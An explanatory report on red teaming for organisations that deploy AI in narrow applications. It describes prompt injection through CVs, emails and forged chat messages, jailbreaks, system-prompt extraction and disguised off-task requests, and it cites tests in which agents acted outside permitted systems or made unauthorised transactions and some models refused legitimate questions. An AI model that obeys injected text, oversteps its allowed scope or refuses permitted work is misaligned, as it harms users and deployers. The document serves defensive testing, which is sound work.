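# Which organisations deploying AI need a red team, and what to test in narrow applications

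## What red teaming is and who builds and deploys AI systems

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before someone else does. In artificial intelligence it usually means probing a model, such as the one behind a chatbot, or the software around it for inputs that lead to harmful, false or unauthorised results. The companies that train large general-purpose models do this routinely. Most organisations that use AI have never trained such a model and instead buy a finished product or build one on someone else's model. People disagree about whether these organisations also need a red team. Much of the disagreement is about what the term covers, who does what in making an AI product, and how limited a "limited" product really is.

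*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, and to Cold War simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers later borrowed it from there.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. This is broad enough to cover almost any test, and specialists interpret it differently. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) holds that imitating a real adversary is the defining feature. Microsoft's red team uses a broader definition.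 *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes operations in which testers played ordinary users with no bad intent, including a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. The team members think harmful output is probably worse when such a user encounters it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and found that a practitioner's discipline shapes whether they treat red teaming as open exploration or as a classification task.

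For an organisation deciding what to do about its own AI, it is useful to define red teaming as an open-ended attempt to make a system fail in ways that matter, from the point of view of an adversary or a careless user. Adversarial testing is a wider term for all testing with inputs chosen to make the system fail, including automated scans.

Either kind of work starts from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, how, and what they could achieve. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) gives the example of a company's AI assistant that can read and send email and has access to private data. Attackers who know a little about the assistant could use a hidden instruction, which the assistant follows, to obtain company data. CSET compares choosing a threat model to deciding how to test a bank vault. Testers need lockpicks to imitate a burglar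 but personnel files to imitate a con artist. If the bank equips them for the wrong crime, their failure to open the vault gives it false confidence.

### How red teaming differs from other checks

A benchmark is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, so anyone can run several models on it and rank them. But it measures only harms that somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's red team wanted to know whether a new model could talk people into scams, so they got it to accept a scammer's objective and connected it to speech software that let it hold a spoken conversation with a victim. No existing dataset would have covered this. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard benchmarks and red teaming as complementary, since what a red team discovers can become material for the next benchmark.

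Penetration testing is closer to AI red teaming. Authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on a network or application to find weaknesses that the owner can then fix. But many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software vulnerability. The two fields have also developed separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning or exploitation of conventional software. Real attackers do not limit themselves to one kind of weakness. In one Microsoft operation, a tester who only prompted the model would have missed the weak point of an AI video service, which was outdated video-processing software that could let a malicious file reach the company's internal resources.

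Automated scans send large numbers of prepared attacks to a system and measure the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. CSET examined 23 tools for red teaming and related evaluation, of which 18 could run tests directly against a target. Some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, come with a fixed set of prompts and a built-in threat model. They are convenient, but a fixed set cannot follow a conversation over several turns or adapt to the target's answers. Others, such as Microsoft's PyRIT, can use one AI model to attack another. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, rightly notes that such automated methods blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. In practice, a test counts as red teaming if a person or a machine changes the attack in response to what it finds.

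Monitoring follows these methods, once the system is in use. It means recording inputs and outputs, watching for trouble and acting on it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organisations in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every call it makes to other software. He reasons that attackers will probably need several tries, so a run of failed calls can expose an attack early.

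Red teaming is one phase of testing, as CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* put it in 2023, and a model that has been red-teamed is not necessarily safe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

### The supply chain

With older kinds of AI, one organisation often collected the data, trained the model and used it. With generative AI, which produces text or images, several organisations share this work. A wide range of products relies on a small number of foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and can be adapted to many tasks.

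A model developer trains a foundation model. It may publish the model for anyone to download and modify, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. An integrator builds an application on a model it did not train. It writes the instructions, may train the model further on its own examples, and connects it to documents, databases or other software. A deployer puts the finished system into use, whether it built the system or bought it. Laws define these roles in their own terms, and usage elsewhere varies. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), "AI developer" covers anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, so an integrator counts as a "downstream" developer.

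One organisation can hold two or all three of these roles. Microsoft trains the Phi family of language models and also builds assistants that connect language models to email and other data. Its red team tests both kinds of product and had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. A shop that buys a ready-made chatbot, by contrast, is only a deployer. If its staff write the chatbot's instructions and connect it to the shop's returns policy, the shop is also an integrator, though it may not realise it.

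These roles matter because weaknesses enter at more than one point. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning notes that a flaw in a foundation model can affect a wide range of applications and their users, which is a reason to expect the model developer to look for it. It adds that building a model into an application can create new openings for attack, such as exposing the application's own data. The model developer cannot see these. Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so has an interest in the conclusion, says a harmless language model becomes potentially hazardous once someone gives it a web browser or a payment system, and compares this to mixing household cleaners that are safe separately but dangerous together.

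### Attacks on applications that use language models

Most of the attacks that concern integrators and deployers exploit the lack of any firm separation between commands and information in the text a language model receives. The application's builder normally writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions in plain language on what the model is for and how it should behave. The software then joins these instructions to whatever the user types and any documents the application fetches, and the model receives it all as a single stream of text. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this weakness completely, and recommends that organisations treat it as a continuing risk to reduce and contain.

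| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An input by which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid | A user wraps a forbidden request in a role-play story, and a chatbot that normally refuses complies |
| Direct prompt injection | Text from the user that overrides the application builder's instructions | A shopper tells a store's chatbot to ignore its instructions and write a school essay, and it does |
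| Indirect prompt injection | An attacker's instructions that arrive in a document, email or web page the model reads | Hidden text in a CV tells a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate |
| Retrieval | Giving a model documents from a collection so that it answers from them | A chatbot looks up the returns policy before it answers a question about refunds |
| Agent | An AI system that takes actions through tools | An assistant issues a refund itself |

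The first two entries overlap, since a user may inject a jailbreak to get past the system prompt. Direct and indirect injection are easier to tell apart. A direct attack comes from the person using the system, while an indirect one comes from a third party who may never touch the system, and its victim is often the user. Retrieval and agents are ordinary features, but the table includes them because they increase the risk. Retrieval can bring in text that a stranger wrote, and an agent can act on a wrong answer, for example by making a wrong payment.

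### Three kinds of narrowness

A narrow application is meant for a limited task, and its users are not supposed to reach the model's general abilities. The methods organisations use to narrow their applications vary widely, and so does the protection these methods provide. Three invented organisations will serve as examples.

A retailer puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours and returns, without access to customer accounts. This application is narrow by instruction, because it uses a general-purpose model with a system prompt that restricts it to the shop's business. The model can still write poems, computer code or legal advice, and only the text of the system prompt restrains it. A prompt injection is an attempt to override that text.

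An insurer uses an assistant, also built on a general-purpose model, that reads claimants' documents and can approve payments of up to $500. The assistant is an agent because it can move money. Its application is also narrow by interface, because claimants have no chat box and can only fill in a form and upload receipts and repair estimates. The fixed fields and buttons restrict what a user can ask for, which blocks the easiest way to jailbreak the model, but each uploaded document still feeds it free text from outside. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same weakness in an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the summary then shows the user a malicious link, although the user typed nothing to the model.

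A bank runs a fraud classifier that takes a fixed set of numbers, such as the amount of a payment, the hour and the age of the account, and returns a score. It is narrow by model, with no general abilities to unlock, and it reads no text, so jailbreaks and prompt injections do not apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "narrow AI" for systems designed to do one task or a few very similar ones. In that strict sense, the bank's classifier is the only narrow AI of the three, because the retailer and the insurer have put general-purpose AI to narrow use.

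A system built on a narrow model can still be attacked. One study cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 100 suspect web pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector of phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. A fraudster who learns what the bank's classifier reacts to can similarly shape payments to evade it.

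### What "needs a dedicated red team" can mean

The claim that the retailer, the insurer or the bank needs a dedicated red team combines three questions with separate answers.

One question is whether the system needs adversarial testing at all. That depends on who can reach the application, what it can see and do, and how bad a failure would be.

An organisation can red team its AI systems without a dedicated red team, meaning standing staff whose main job is to attack those systems. Official definitions tend to assume such a team without arguing for it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms*, for example, adds to its definition of AI red teaming that dedicated red teams most often perform it. That may be a fair description of large technology companies, but it doesn't show that the work requires such a team. An organisation can hire an outside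 firm for a fortnight, and Majumdar and colleagues argue that managers, lawyers and risk officers can take part too, since much of red teaming consists of questioning assumptions.

Another question is whether the testers must be independent of the people who built the system. Independence comes in degrees. Microsoft's red team, for example, only identifies risks, and separate product teams develop the remedies, but both are part of the same company. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a 2025 paper on public red teaming, reports that many specialists want more independence than this and have urged AI developers to bring in public, third-party testing.

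An organisation can have any one of these without the others. The retailer could decide that its chatbot needs a day of hostile questions without hiring anyone. The insurer could employ two full-time testers who report to the manager of the claims assistant, which would give it a dedicated red team with very little independence.

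## What the model developer tests and what it leaves to others

Before an integrator decides what to test, it should find out what the model's developer has already tested. Large developers publish much of this in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests, results and safeguards. A system card will cover viruses and software exploits at length but not a particular retailer's returns policy, because the developer and the integrator know different things and can fix different things.

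### How the two positions differ

| | Model developer | Integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | Almost anything, in products it may never see | One task or a few, for users it can describe |
| Access | The model's internals and safeguards, but not the application | The application's instructions, documents and tools, but usually only the model's outputs |
| Expertise | Specialists in fields such as virology and software exploits | Staff who know the business and how people cheat it |
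| Dangerous capabilities | Can measure and restrict them | Inherits them with the model |
| Power to fix | Can retrain the model, filter its output and close accounts | Can change instructions, tools, permissions or supplier |

What counts as a failure depends on how the model is used. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, point out that a model for novelists might reasonably write about crime or sex, while one that tutors children in maths should not. A developer that sells the same model to both businesses has to choose a general policy that suits neither perfectly. Wang and colleagues want red teams to test each product against its own safety specification instead. For the retailer, that might include a rule that the chatbot never promises a refund the returns policy doesn't allow. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, offer an argument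 and no experiment, but it's hard to see how a developer could test a rule it hasn't read.

The developer has far more access to the model than an integrator does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's own red teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, neither of which outside interfaces expose. OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming firms a special connection that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. An integrator normally sees only an answer or a refusal. But it can see its own system prompt, its document collection and the permissions of every tool, which OpenAI's testers did not have.

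The model developer and the organisation deploying the model can each make fixes that the other can't. Suppose the insurer discovers that a sentence hidden in a repair estimate can change the amount its assistant pays. The insurer can't retrain the model, but it can lower the $500 limit, require a person to approve payments to new bank accounts, or remove the payment tool. The developer can't impose these limits. David C doubts that anyone will completely fix prompt injection, so they may protect the insurer better than a retrained model would.

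This division of labour does not apply to the bank's fraud classifier, because the classifier is not built on a foundation model. The bank therefore has no system card to draw on, and whoever trained the classifier has to test it.

### What developers tested in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated its dangerous capabilities under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI considers a lack of practical laboratory skill one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tested how well Astra could troubleshoot experiments. Astra scored about 56% on 322 virology questions, compared with an average of 22.1% for human specialists and a warning line of 31% set by OpenAI. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, as a precaution, Astra passed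 the warning line on three of four troubleshooting tests, so OpenAI treats it as High.

For the "Critical" level, which concerns help for experts who want to create something new, OpenAI used unpublished data from scientific collaborators. It also ran some tests on a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests.

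The cyber tests were at least as demanding. In a laboratory, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without giving hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws and had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. It broke into the kernel in less than 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

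In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges that the model has capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It found no indication that the model can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

An ordinary integrator cannot repeat this work because it has no helpful-only version of the model, no unpublished laboratory data and no virologists. It might also lose access to the model by trying, since OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts whose traffic crosses its biological or cyber risk thresholds.

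An integrator usually doesn't need to repeat this testing either. Whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment depends on the model, and connecting it to a retailer's returns policy won't give it that ability. The retailer has more reason to worry that someone will use its chatbot to reach the model anonymously. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting a customer that serves many people attach a safety identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive user without penalising the whole application.

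A company that builds tools for biologists or security researchers is an exception, because it works close to the dangerous capabilities and may need special access from the developer. The reasoning also changes for an integrator that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, because the download doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers. In comments on draft US government guidance, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, two US non-profits, say that the developer of a downloadable model may not be able to test or protect a particular use, whereas the deployer may be.

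Developers also test some things that directly concern the insurer, above all indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which tried 1,810 curated attacks on a version with safeguards on. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

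The newer model did better on both tests, so the results can help the insurer choose between the two models. They don't measure the insurer's own risk, because they depend on which attacks the testers selected and how many tries they allowed, and a fraudster can keep submitting claims.

### Whether the results carry over to an application

CDT and Data & Society give two reasons why a developer's assessment may be a poor guide to an application's risks. The developer may have measured something that matters little in the application. For instance, a tendency to agree with users is a plausible warning sign for manipulation, but is of little use in assessing an app that only sets reminders. Integrators also change the model's circumstances, and sometimes unintentionally undo its safeguards.

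Retrieval is a very common change of this kind, and one might expect a chatbot to become safer if it answers only from a company's vetted documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested that expectation in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation). They put 5,592 harmful questions from existing test sets to eleven models in three settings. In the first, the model answered from its own knowledge. In the second, it received five paragraphs that a search program had fetched from English Wikipedia, and was told to use only those. In the third, it could use both the paragraphs and its own knowledge. The questions were direct requests for things a model should refuse, without jailbreaks. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

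Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. It made almost no difference whether the researchers allowed the model to use its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Retrieval also increased the number of risk categories in which it failed from 7 to all 16, including misinformation and political campaigning, where it had previously been safe.

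Retrieved documents can be unsafe, since even Wikipedia describes famous computer viruses, but too few were unsafe to explain the overall rise in unsafe answers. An and colleagues had two models check every set of retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Unsafe answers were much more common with those sets, but 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for eight of the models.

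| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval, safe documents | Retrieval, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

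An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe, and noticed two patterns. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning an article about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases the model added dangerous material from its own knowledge, although its instructions forbade this and it would have withheld the same material without retrieval.

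The researchers suspect that the cause lies in safety training, in which developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive on their own. A request to summarise relevant sources looks like a different task, so the model may not refuse, and once it starts answering it uses everything it knows. This explanation fits the finding that a single document was enough to change the models' behaviour and that more documents generally made it worse. It remains a conjecture, because the researchers did not examine what happened inside the models.

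Some of the results are reassuring for an integrator that relies on the developer's safety tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed when the retrieved documents were safe. The models' safety ranking also stayed mostly the same, so An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. A developer's safety results are therefore still a sensible basis for choosing a model.

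Safety scores measured without retrieval are a weaker basis for skipping one's own test when the application uses retrieval. Without retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B both gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time. When given safe documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers about eleven times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An integrator who had only the scores without retrieval could not have predicted which model would be safer with it.

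A low score can make a model look safe when it is just bad at the task. Gemma-7B, for example, seemed to get slightly safer with safe documents, but it also refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents lacked the answer.

An and colleagues then tried jailbreaks, where retrieval had the opposite effect. They used two automated methods that search for text to add to a harmful question until the model complies. These jailbreaks worked well on Llama-3-8B without retrieval, but most failed once the model also received documents. Jailbreaks tailored to a fixed set of documents did better, but they became much less effective in realistic use because the added text changed which documents the search program fetched.

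This doesn't mean that retrieval protects an application against jailbreaks. Both methods require access to the model's internals, and the researchers tried them on only 50 questions for each of two models. The results may not apply to an attacker who rephrases a request over several turns. If an integrator tests an application with retrieval using a collection of known jailbreaks, the result may be reassuring but uninformative, whereas plain harmful questions expose the weakness.

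The study was also limited to one search method and one collection of documents, and a company's archive might have a different effect. It applied the same definition of harm everywhere, so unauthorised legal advice counted as unsafe, although an application that searches legislation exists to answer legal questions. Most importantly, all eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for a 2026 model. The effect might be smaller, larger or absent in the model an integrator has chosen. The integrator can find out fairly easily by asking its application the same forbidden questions with and without documents.

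### Instructions, tools and further training

Evidence from 2026 confirms that the set-up around a model still affects its safety, though this evidence concerns instructions and tools. OpenAI gave its models deliberately ambiguous tasks in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. It compared their behaviour with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, that rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while the rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it).

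The newer model therefore depended much less on its instructions. But an insurer that still ran GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote its own instructions without such a policy could see results closer to the worse figure. OpenAI built these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates are useful for comparing the two set-ups but don't describe everyday use.

Anthropic similarly found that in ordinary conversation Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, than through the bare API it sells to integrators. The difference came from safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt. An integrator who judges the model by its behaviour on claude.ai and then builds on the bare API is using a less cautious product.

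Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. Unlike instructions, it changes the model itself. CDT and Data & Society warn that it can easily undo a developer's safeguards, even when the examples look harmless and nobody intends it, citing Qi and colleagues (2023) and He, Xia and Henderson (2024). Wang and colleagues write that someone with full access to a model can generally break its safeguards with a little fine-tuning. All of this evidence comes from older models, and researchers have been working on safeguards that survive modification. Until a developer can show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, an integrator that fine-tunes should treat the published safety results as results for a different model.

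CDT and Data & Society add that some prompting techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, can weaken safeguards too. Their evidence is also from 2023, but it is more outdated because developers now train models to reason before they answer. Integrators can't switch this off in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

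### The Bing Chat case

Microsoft's preparations for Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, are a rare public example of one company testing both a model and an application. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Microsoft and OpenAI, describes them in its *Issue Brief* on red teaming.

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, and it eventually recruited 41. Microsoft learned of the model that October and assembled more than 20 specialists from fields including law, policy, engineering and security. They tested the raw model without any protections from Microsoft, and also consulted national security specialists. They tried to find as many kinds of failure as possible, and produced a list of risks for the product teams to watch.

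More than 50 Microsoft specialists tested Bing Chat during its development, with the application's protections in place. They worked in weekly rounds, each focused on particular features and risks, and passed their findings to the teams responsible for measuring and reducing harm. They started with the list from the raw model but also found what the brief calls "a series of new risks", and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them. The company concluded that it needed to test both the model and the application repeatedly.

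The case only partly supports that conclusion. The brief doesn't name the risks found in either round, so a reader can't tell how serious the new ones were or whether they came from the search feature. A larger group also spent many weeks testing the application, and might have found new problems in the raw model with the same effort. Bing Chat also took questions on any subject. The retailer's chatbot has fewer features that could go wrong, and its owner will rarely get the early access to a raw model that Microsoft had. The retailer can still learn from the case that two earlier rounds of expert testing had not found all the problems.

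### What to ask the developer

A small integrator can't expect a meeting with OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can find many of the answers in system cards and technical documentation. A deployer that buys a finished product can ask the vendor the same questions. If no answer is available, it is up to the integrator to test or limit the behaviour in question.

- *Which model did you test, and will that model answer all our requests?* This settles whether the published results apply. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A company that builds a security tool on Opus 5.5 may therefore need the older model's results as well.

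- *Which safeguards were on during the tests, and which ones do we get?* OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the extra filters that it uses in production, so those scores leave out part of the protection. Its monitoring for agents that exceed their instructions, by contrast, depends on the connection an integrator uses. It doesn't cover one interface, called Chat Completions, and for some requests through another it can raise an alert but can't pause the agent. From the answer the insurer learns whether it has to build its own emergency stop.

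- *What instructions did the model have?* If a developer got its good results with a particular system prompt or confirmation policy, the integrator should copy the relevant parts or expect worse. The security vendor NeuralTrust says that Anthropic itself recommends that integrators add safeguards comparable to those on claude.ai.

- *Did you test the model with retrieval and with tools like ours?* A yes, with separate figures, gives the integrator a baseline for its own results. If the developer tested only the bare model, the comparison with and without documents moves to the top of the integrator's list.

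- *How often do prompt injections succeed, in which settings and after how many attempts?* Developers have differed in how much of this they publish. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts, and that Google claimed improvements for Gemini 3 without giving absolute rates. Good figures help an integrator compare models and decide how much an agent may do without human approval.

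- *What happens to the safeguards if we fine-tune the model?* The answer determines whether the integrator can keep relying on the developer's tests or must repeat the relevant safety tests after each round of training.

- *May we attack our own application, and what happens if one of our users attacks it?* An integrator needs to know before it starts whether hostile test messages could get its account suspended. It should also ask about safety identifiers, so that one abusive customer doesn't cost everyone else the service.

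- *Who outside the company tested the model, and what could they not test?* Anthropic names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI is open about a gap in one outside assessment of Astra: the UK's AI Security Institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow the model when it acts as an agent. This helps an integrator decide how much weight the developer's own claims can bear.

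- *What got worse in this version, and how will we hear about changes?* A new model is not safer in every respect. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 improved in long conversations about biological weapons but did worse in those about tracking and surveillance. OpenAI amended its Astra card on three dates in the first month, once to correct health scores after a faulty set-up. An integrator that knows what changed can rerun the tests that the change affects, instead of all of them or none.

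## Whether a narrow application stays narrow

How a developer's test results apply to an integrator depends on which of the model's abilities users can reach through the application. The retailer has few behaviours to test if its chatbot can discuss only opening hours and returns, but far more if customers can also get computer code or legal advice from it. To keep users to the task, the retailer relies on a written instruction, the insurer on a form and the bank on the model's own limits.

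### Narrow by instruction

The retailer relies on its system prompt, and so do most small websites with a chatbot. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot built on a commercial model. They recovered the system prompts of 219 live chatbots and found that 97% included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's purpose. Most owners had barely changed a standard template.

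An instruction to stay on task works only when the model obeys it. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over a user's messages, but models don't always do so. A model may not recognise a request as off-task, or may recognise it and help anyway.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 restricted assistants, such as one for bank customers and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt included lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour, examples and a stock reply for off-task questions, so it was probably more thorough than a small retailer's. The researchers asked each assistant 3,351 unrelated exam questions. They then had another AI model disguise the questions as part of the assistant's business, while still asking for the same information. They also asked each assistant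 50 legitimate questions to check whether it refused too much. The table gives the English results for ten of the 26 models.

| Model | Plain off-task questions answered | Disguised off-task questions answered | Legitimate questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1% | 62.7% | 3.3% |
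| GPT-4o mini | 2.4% | 7.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.1% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Mistral (24B) | 0.1% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 0.7% | 71.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 19.6% | 64.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 30.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

The same instructions kept some models on task almost perfectly but hardly worked on others. Disguising an off-task question made most models much more likely to answer it, though Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception for no obvious reason. A low rate of off-task answers can also come from excessive caution, as with GPT-4o mini, which refused more than a third of the legitimate questions.

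After an HR assistant running on Llama-3.3 had answered one disguised question it should have refused, its refusal rate for other disguised questions fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

Lei and colleagues also tried having the application repeat a reminder of the system prompt after each user message. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still answered 98% of legitimate ones. But it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43% of legitimate questions. An integrator therefore has to test a remedy on its own model, using both real customer questions and off-task ones.

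Customers rarely type exam questions, and all these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't predict how a 2026 chatbot will behave. The large differences between models are still a good reason to measure.

The wording of the system prompt also affects whether an application stays narrow. Kaya and colleagues simulated a sales assistant for water bottles on 11 commercial models and tried to make it write a short program. When the prompt only described the sales role, an attack typed into the chat succeeded in 11 of 110 runs, all on two Gemini models. (This count comes from their results table; their text puts the rate at about 20%.) When the prompt also forbade tasks unrelated to the role, the attack failed in all 110 runs. Adding that one sentence takes a retailer almost no effort, though a persistent attacker might do better, since the researchers deliberately used simple attacks.

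An agent is more likely to break written limits when it can't reach its goal within them. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests this with agents that probe computer systems for security flaws, under a written statement of which systems they may touch. When the only path to the goal lay outside the permitted systems, agents went outside them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Customer service rarely creates this conflict, so the rates don't transfer to a shop's chatbot, but they show that written limits were still failing in tests published in September 2026.

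### Cases from 2026

In spring 2026, people shared screenshots of company chatbots that appeared to write code for strangers. Reporters could confirm only some of the stories.

The best-supported case is Amazon's bot. Users posted examples of it writing a short program or giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and reporters later reproduced this kind of misuse for CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026).

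Other journalists had mixed results with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports that Rufus compared two families of computer chips on the first try, but then broke off an answer about whether the AI bubble would burst, and further attempts failed. One reader objected that a question about chips suits a shop that sells computers. In Punto Informatico's *L'assistente AI di Amazon va oltre lo shopping*, Rufus answered the same question about chips in full and added links to laptops, but refused a question about the future of the AI industry. Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, so these tests describe a past product, although Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* reports that the new assistant looks very similar in practice.

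It remains disputed whether Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write code. A company spokeswoman told CIO that the viral image was fake and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one developer worked out how Pepper's chat window communicates with its server, and another used this to connect Pepper to a coding tool. Chipotle then changed the system. CX Foundation (2026), which covers customer service, also reports that Chipotle fixed the problem. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the company's denial.

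A similar claim about McDonald's was probably false. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said an internal investigation had found no evidence for it. Screenshots are therefore weak evidence of how common off-task use is, and even the confirmed cases rest on a handful of attempts each.

### Narrow by interface

The insurer's claimants see only a form, so software limits what they can ask for, as the system prompt does for the retailer's customers. A claimant can't ask for a poem if the server accepts only a policy number, a date and a category of damage.

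The server has to enforce this, however, because a technically skilled visitor can bypass the page and send the server messages the form wouldn't allow. Kaya and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in eight of the 17 chatbot plugins, used by about 8,000 websites. These plugins accepted the conversation record from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had changed it, so a visitor could add messages that seemed to come from the chatbot or its owner.

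On 300 live websites, asking for the confidential system prompt worked in 1% of cases, rising to 56% with a forged message from the owner. The water-bottle assistant's instruction against unrelated tasks stopped every attack typed into the chat, but the assistant wrote the program in 38% of runs when the researchers forged one of its own messages. An integrator that tests only by typing into the chat window would miss this weakness, and so would the model developer.

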